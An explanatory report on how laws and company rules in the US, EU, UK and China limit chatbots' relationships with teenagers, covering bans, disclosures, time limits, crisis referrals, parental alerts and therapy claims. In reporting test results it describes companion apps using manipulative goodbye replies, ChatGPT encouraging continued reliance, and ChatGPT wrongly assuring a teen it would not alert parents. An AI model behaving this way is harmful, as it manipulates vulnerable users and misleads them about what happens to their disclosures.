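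One reason is that companion chatbots may slow teenagers' social development. Teenagers learn to handle disagreement and disappointment by dealing with people who have their own moods and needs. A companion that is always available and never hurt gives them little practice at this, and an anxious or isolated teenager may find it easier than making a friend. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it because the long trials studied adults.

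The evidence that safeguards are weak is stronger. When Brewster and colleagues tested companion apps with teenagers' crises, the apps usually responded badly. Some teenagers like the apps, but that is a weak defense, as it would be for a medicine with the same record.

A ban would also take support away from teenagers who have nobody else to confide in. Many of the AI users in Surgo Health's survey said they were in that position. A boy whose father hits him could lose the only place where he talks about it. That is a reason to have something better ready before closing a bad chatbot, but not a reason to leave him with it.

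Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that blanket bans and age verification are ineffective measures copied from social media policy. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. One weakness of this approach is that parental controls depend on parents. In Common Sense Media's experience with social media, these controls don't help most families because people don't understand or use them.

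A ban's effect also depends on where teenagers go next. Suppose 100 teenagers in crisis used chatbots that failed at the rates the Singapore study found. If they all moved from Character.AI's "Best Friend" to Grok, the number whose conversation had at least five harmful flags would fall only from 85 to about 83. If they all moved to ChatGPT instead, it would fall to about 17.

These figures come from simulated users of various ages, so they can't predict what real teenagers would experience. But they suggest that closing one companion app achieves little if a similar one stays open. No published study seems to have followed Character.AI's teenage users after its ban to see whether they moved to other apps, turned to people or just stopped.

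The case for barring minors is much stronger for companion apps than for general-purpose chatbots. Companion apps have done worse in crisis tests and offer less besides company. A ban on ChatGPT would also take away help with homework and practical questions, and push some teenagers toward products that perform worse.

New York's law, by contrast, restricts features instead of closing products. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version, that the bill's definitions were so broad that it would in effect ban minors from useful tools. Minors could lose access if companies choose to exclude them because that is cheaper than removing the features.

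### What relationship a chatbot may simulate

OpenAI's rules for users under 18 cover more than sex and romance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT shouldn't speak romantically to teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or give the impression that it is conscious or has feelings. The American Psychological Association (APA) reviewed an early draft of these rules in 2025.

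Common Sense Media tested the rules with 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the August launch. Most of its other answers about itself also hardly changed. It told a tester its favorite color was "probably deep blue" and that it liked jumping from random questions to science. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

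The romance filter also missed messages that only implied a relationship. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as if it were the user's partner. A rule against certain requests is easier to enforce than a rule against a kind of relationship, because a relationship can build up over many messages that look harmless.

When testers described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive brother, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT, though the teenager might benefit just as much from talking to someone then.

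New York's list is broader than OpenAI's. Its 12 categories of banned output include, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, those that suggest the chatbot is human, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, present the chatbot's own opinions or emotional appeals, or flatter the user. Read literally, these categories could cover a chatbot that tells a student which of two poems it prefers or calls itself the student's tutor.

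### How warm a chatbot should be

In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, a friendlier chatbot increased attachment without improving people's emotional or social health. This supports limits on warmth, since it suggests that users would lose little if a company made its chatbot less warm.

But the participants in that trial weren't in crisis. Someone who has just written that they want to die needs to feel taken seriously, and clinicians say a chatbot should offer supportive conversation. A teenager who gets a cold answer might also switch to a friendlier app with weaker safeguards.

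Common Sense Media objects even to phrases such as "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting", because they imply that ChatGPT has mental states. This seems too strict. A girl whose boyfriend has left her can read "that sounds upsetting" as ordinary politeness, and removing it would make the chatbot worse at comforting her without doing much to reduce dependence. Claims that the chatbot misses her or will be hurt if she leaves are much harder to justify, and a sensible rule would restrict those while allowing ordinary sympathy.

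Nearly all the new limits protect minors, although most of the experimental evidence of harm comes from adults, including the French trial in which daily personal conversations left people lonelier. Elgan, a technology writer, argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the teen version shows OpenAI could remove harmful features for everyone but chooses not to.

The usual reply is that adults may decide for themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, takes roughly this position. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should help people notice consequences they might regret, but not replace their decision with its own guess about what they would want on reflection.

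By this reasoning, if a man tells ChatGPT he would rather talk to it than go to his brother's birthday dinner, ChatGPT could say that he might regret missing the dinner but should let him decide. That respects his choice, though he can easily ignore the advice if he keeps making the same choice night after night. The update also dropped passages about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI treated as style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because he considers them more than style guidance.

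### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. If the company knows the user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. New York's companion chatbot law, which according to AlgeriaTech has applied since November 5, 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours for users of any age.

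The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It doesn't require reminders at set intervals.

Reminders that a chatbot is software are accurate and easy to provide, and they could help a young child or someone who is losing touch with reality. They may do little for most people who are attached to a chatbot, because those people already know what it is. In Sahandi and Banks's survey, people could feel very close to an AI without believing it had a mind. Reminders also don't give lonely users, such as a widow who uses Replika, anyone else to talk to.

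A reminder that the chatbot is an AI could also hurt if it comes at the wrong time. A teenager who has just described being assaulted might take "I'm only an AI" as a refusal to listen. Some people confide in a chatbot because no person is involved, so the reminder might make them more willing to share.

When testers asked ChatGPT what scared it, it described fears in the first person and added a disclaimer at the beginning or end of its answer. A chatbot can therefore satisfy a disclosure rule and still talk as though it had feelings.

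None of the long trials described earlier tested reminders. Researchers could give all participants the same chatbot, randomly assign them to see a reminder every half hour, every three hours or never, and compare their emotional dependence after a few months. They should also ask what participants were discussing when the reminder appeared, since that may matter more than the interval.

### Limits on time and attention

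A reminder every three hours misses most heavy use. A girl who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night spends about 60 hours a month on it and never sees a reminder. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that set the interval at two hours of continuous use, which she would only just reach.

OpenAI promises teenagers break reminders, but Common Sense Media's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts. Each appeared in a single conversation of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The software apparently counts time separately for each chat, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject may never see a reminder.

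This could also weaken the state laws, because a company that treats each new chat as a new interaction could argue that three hours have never passed. A regulator could prevent this by counting all the time someone spends in the app each day.

A fixed limit is harder to ignore than a reminder. Parents with a linked account can set Quiet Hours, during which ChatGPT won't open for their teenager. Common Sense Media found that Quiet Hours worked unless the teenager changed their device's time zone. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California passed laws in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions.

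A time limit can do harm if it cuts off someone in trouble. A boy who admits to suicidal thoughts one minute before Quiet Hours begin shouldn't lose the conversation. The app could end ordinary chats at the set time but still let users reach a crisis counselor.

Companies can also stop using tactics to hold people's attention, such as the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in most of the companion apps they tested. Replies such as "Please don't leave" would probably fall under New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an extra minute of conversation is very unlikely to count as significant harm.

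In ChatGPT for Teens, some of the pressure to continue comes from features unrelated to the conversation. The app prompted a tester to rate it on the App Store an hour into an exchange about disordered eating. In another conversation, where the tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, it prompted them to say which of two replies they preferred. OpenAI could turn off such requests whenever its systems detect a crisis, which would not require retraining its model.

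### When a chatbot has to involve another person

SB 243 requires companies to have and publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. New York's earlier law also requires a procedure for detecting thoughts of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to such a service. These requirements cover users of every age, but having a procedure doesn't ensure that the chatbot follows it.

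In Common Sense Media's test, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts should receive a referral. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to a 13-year-old included each kind of help.

| Reply included | Before the August 2026 launch | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
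| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more overall, but the change varied by subject. They fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% for depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings didn't necessarily cause any of these changes.

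More referrals aren't always better. ChatGPT suggested a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which needed one, and a teenager who keeps seeing such messages may stop reading them. More worryingly, ChatGPT almost stopped asking the questions it needs to find out how serious the danger is. Before the launch, virtually all of its replies to the crisis prompts included a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint right now, but afterwards only 13% did.

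The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. For instance, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and told her to see a pediatrician.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI can alert a parent directly if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. To find out what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new linked accounts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

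Two alerts did arrive for each of two accounts that testers had used for weeks. On the older account, they came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how alarming a single conversation is.

OpenAI offered another explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for longer and others hadn't, so the delay can't explain every missing alert. But unlike the others, the accounts that did produce alerts had been linked for weeks and contained many conversations about mental health.

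To separate these explanations, testers could link several accounts, use them only for homework for two weeks, and then have one explicit conversation about suicide. If the alert came quickly, the linking delay probably caused the earlier failures. If it didn't, Common Sense Media would be right that a first disclosure can go unnoticed.

In other tests, the nonprofit found that some mental health apps for teenagers were faster, with a parent getting a phone call within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and false alarms are a bigger problem for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

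An alert can also put a teenager in danger. One test character, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting him might be the worst possible response. Companies could let teenagers name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counselor, though a teenager might pick someone who would do nothing.

Teenagers should at least know that their parents could receive an alert. In one test on a linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told the user that it would not contact their parents. A teenager who confides because of that promise, and whose parents are then alerted, may not confide in anyone again.

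### Whether a chatbot may act as a therapist

A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but AI can't make treatment decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that a chatbot can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data.

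The case for such laws is that someone who believes a chatbot is a qualified therapist may follow bad advice or stop looking for care. A therapist needs training and a license, and a client can complain to a board that can take the license away. A Character.AI character called "Therapist" has no training, license or board oversight, and it had the highest rate of harmful conversations in the Singapore study. In a 2025 health advisory, the APA warned against using chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional.

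But these laws mostly restrict what companies offer or claim, and people still decide for themselves what to use. Someone can tell ChatGPT about their panic attacks every night even if it isn't marketed as a therapist.

A strict ban on therapy chatbots might therefore keep out a product like Therabot, which reduced symptoms in a randomized trial, while leaving ChatGPT available for the same conversations with less supervision. It would make more sense to let companies make claims that trials support about their therapy chatbots, and to require clinical supervision and reports of harm. The law could still prohibit chatbot characters that pretend to have a license.

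General-purpose chatbots would need a different rule, because nobody can stop users from bringing up their feelings. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often failed to recognize mental health conditions, although they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. Regulators could require companies to test for this and publish the results. OpenAI already publishes some tests of its own, including one for emotional reliance in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), but it also decides what counts as passing.

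### Which products the laws cover

A law can miss most emotional support use if it covers only products sold as companions. SB 243 instead defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose chatbot can fit the definition, but a company could dispute whether its product does.

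New York's new definition is clearer about which chatbots it covers. As quoted in Bot Mutiny, it includes any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects. A bank's chatbot that will also discuss a breakup would therefore be covered. ChatGPT presumably would be too, although the law names no products.

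McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that technology companies were trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for "general" assistants would leave the chatbots that most people use for support outside the rules.

Britain has had a similar difficulty with its Online Safety Act, which was written for social media. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that users create and share with others. A private conversation with a company's own chatbot is harder to fit under the Act.

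### Penalties and enforcement

| Measure | Status | Main limits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In effect since November 2025 | Regular notices that the companion isn't human; a procedure for suicidal thoughts | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | In effect since January 2026 | Notices, break reminders for known minors, a published crisis procedure | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
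| New York S9051B | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 12 categories of features barred for minors | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Introduced October 2025 | No AI companions for minors; age checks for all chatbot users; a notice every 30 minutes | Up to $100,000 |

The size of a penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a court treated one manipulative feature as a single violation of New York's new law, the $25,000 penalty would be negligible for a large company. If it counted each minor who used the feature as a separate violation, 1,000 minors would bring the total to $25 million.

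Enforcement also depends on someone noticing violations. New York's law creates a website where the public can complain, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). But a teenager who enjoys being flattered won't complain about it, and a parent can't see the conversation. California's September 2026 legislation may work better because it requires developers to assess risks to children every year and submit their products to independent audits. An auditor could run tests like Common Sense Media's without waiting for a complaint.

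The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it wasn't accusing any company of breaking the law.

Congress has considered several approaches since the GUARD Act. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled in June 2026, would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that a July bill from Senators Kim and Husted would ban chatbots from romantic interactions with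 children and require parental safeguards.

The House passed a children's online safety package in late June, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

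Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warns that they could produce a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with. A single federal standard would be simpler for companies. How well it protected teenagers would depend on whether it matched the stricter state laws or overrode them with weaker rules.
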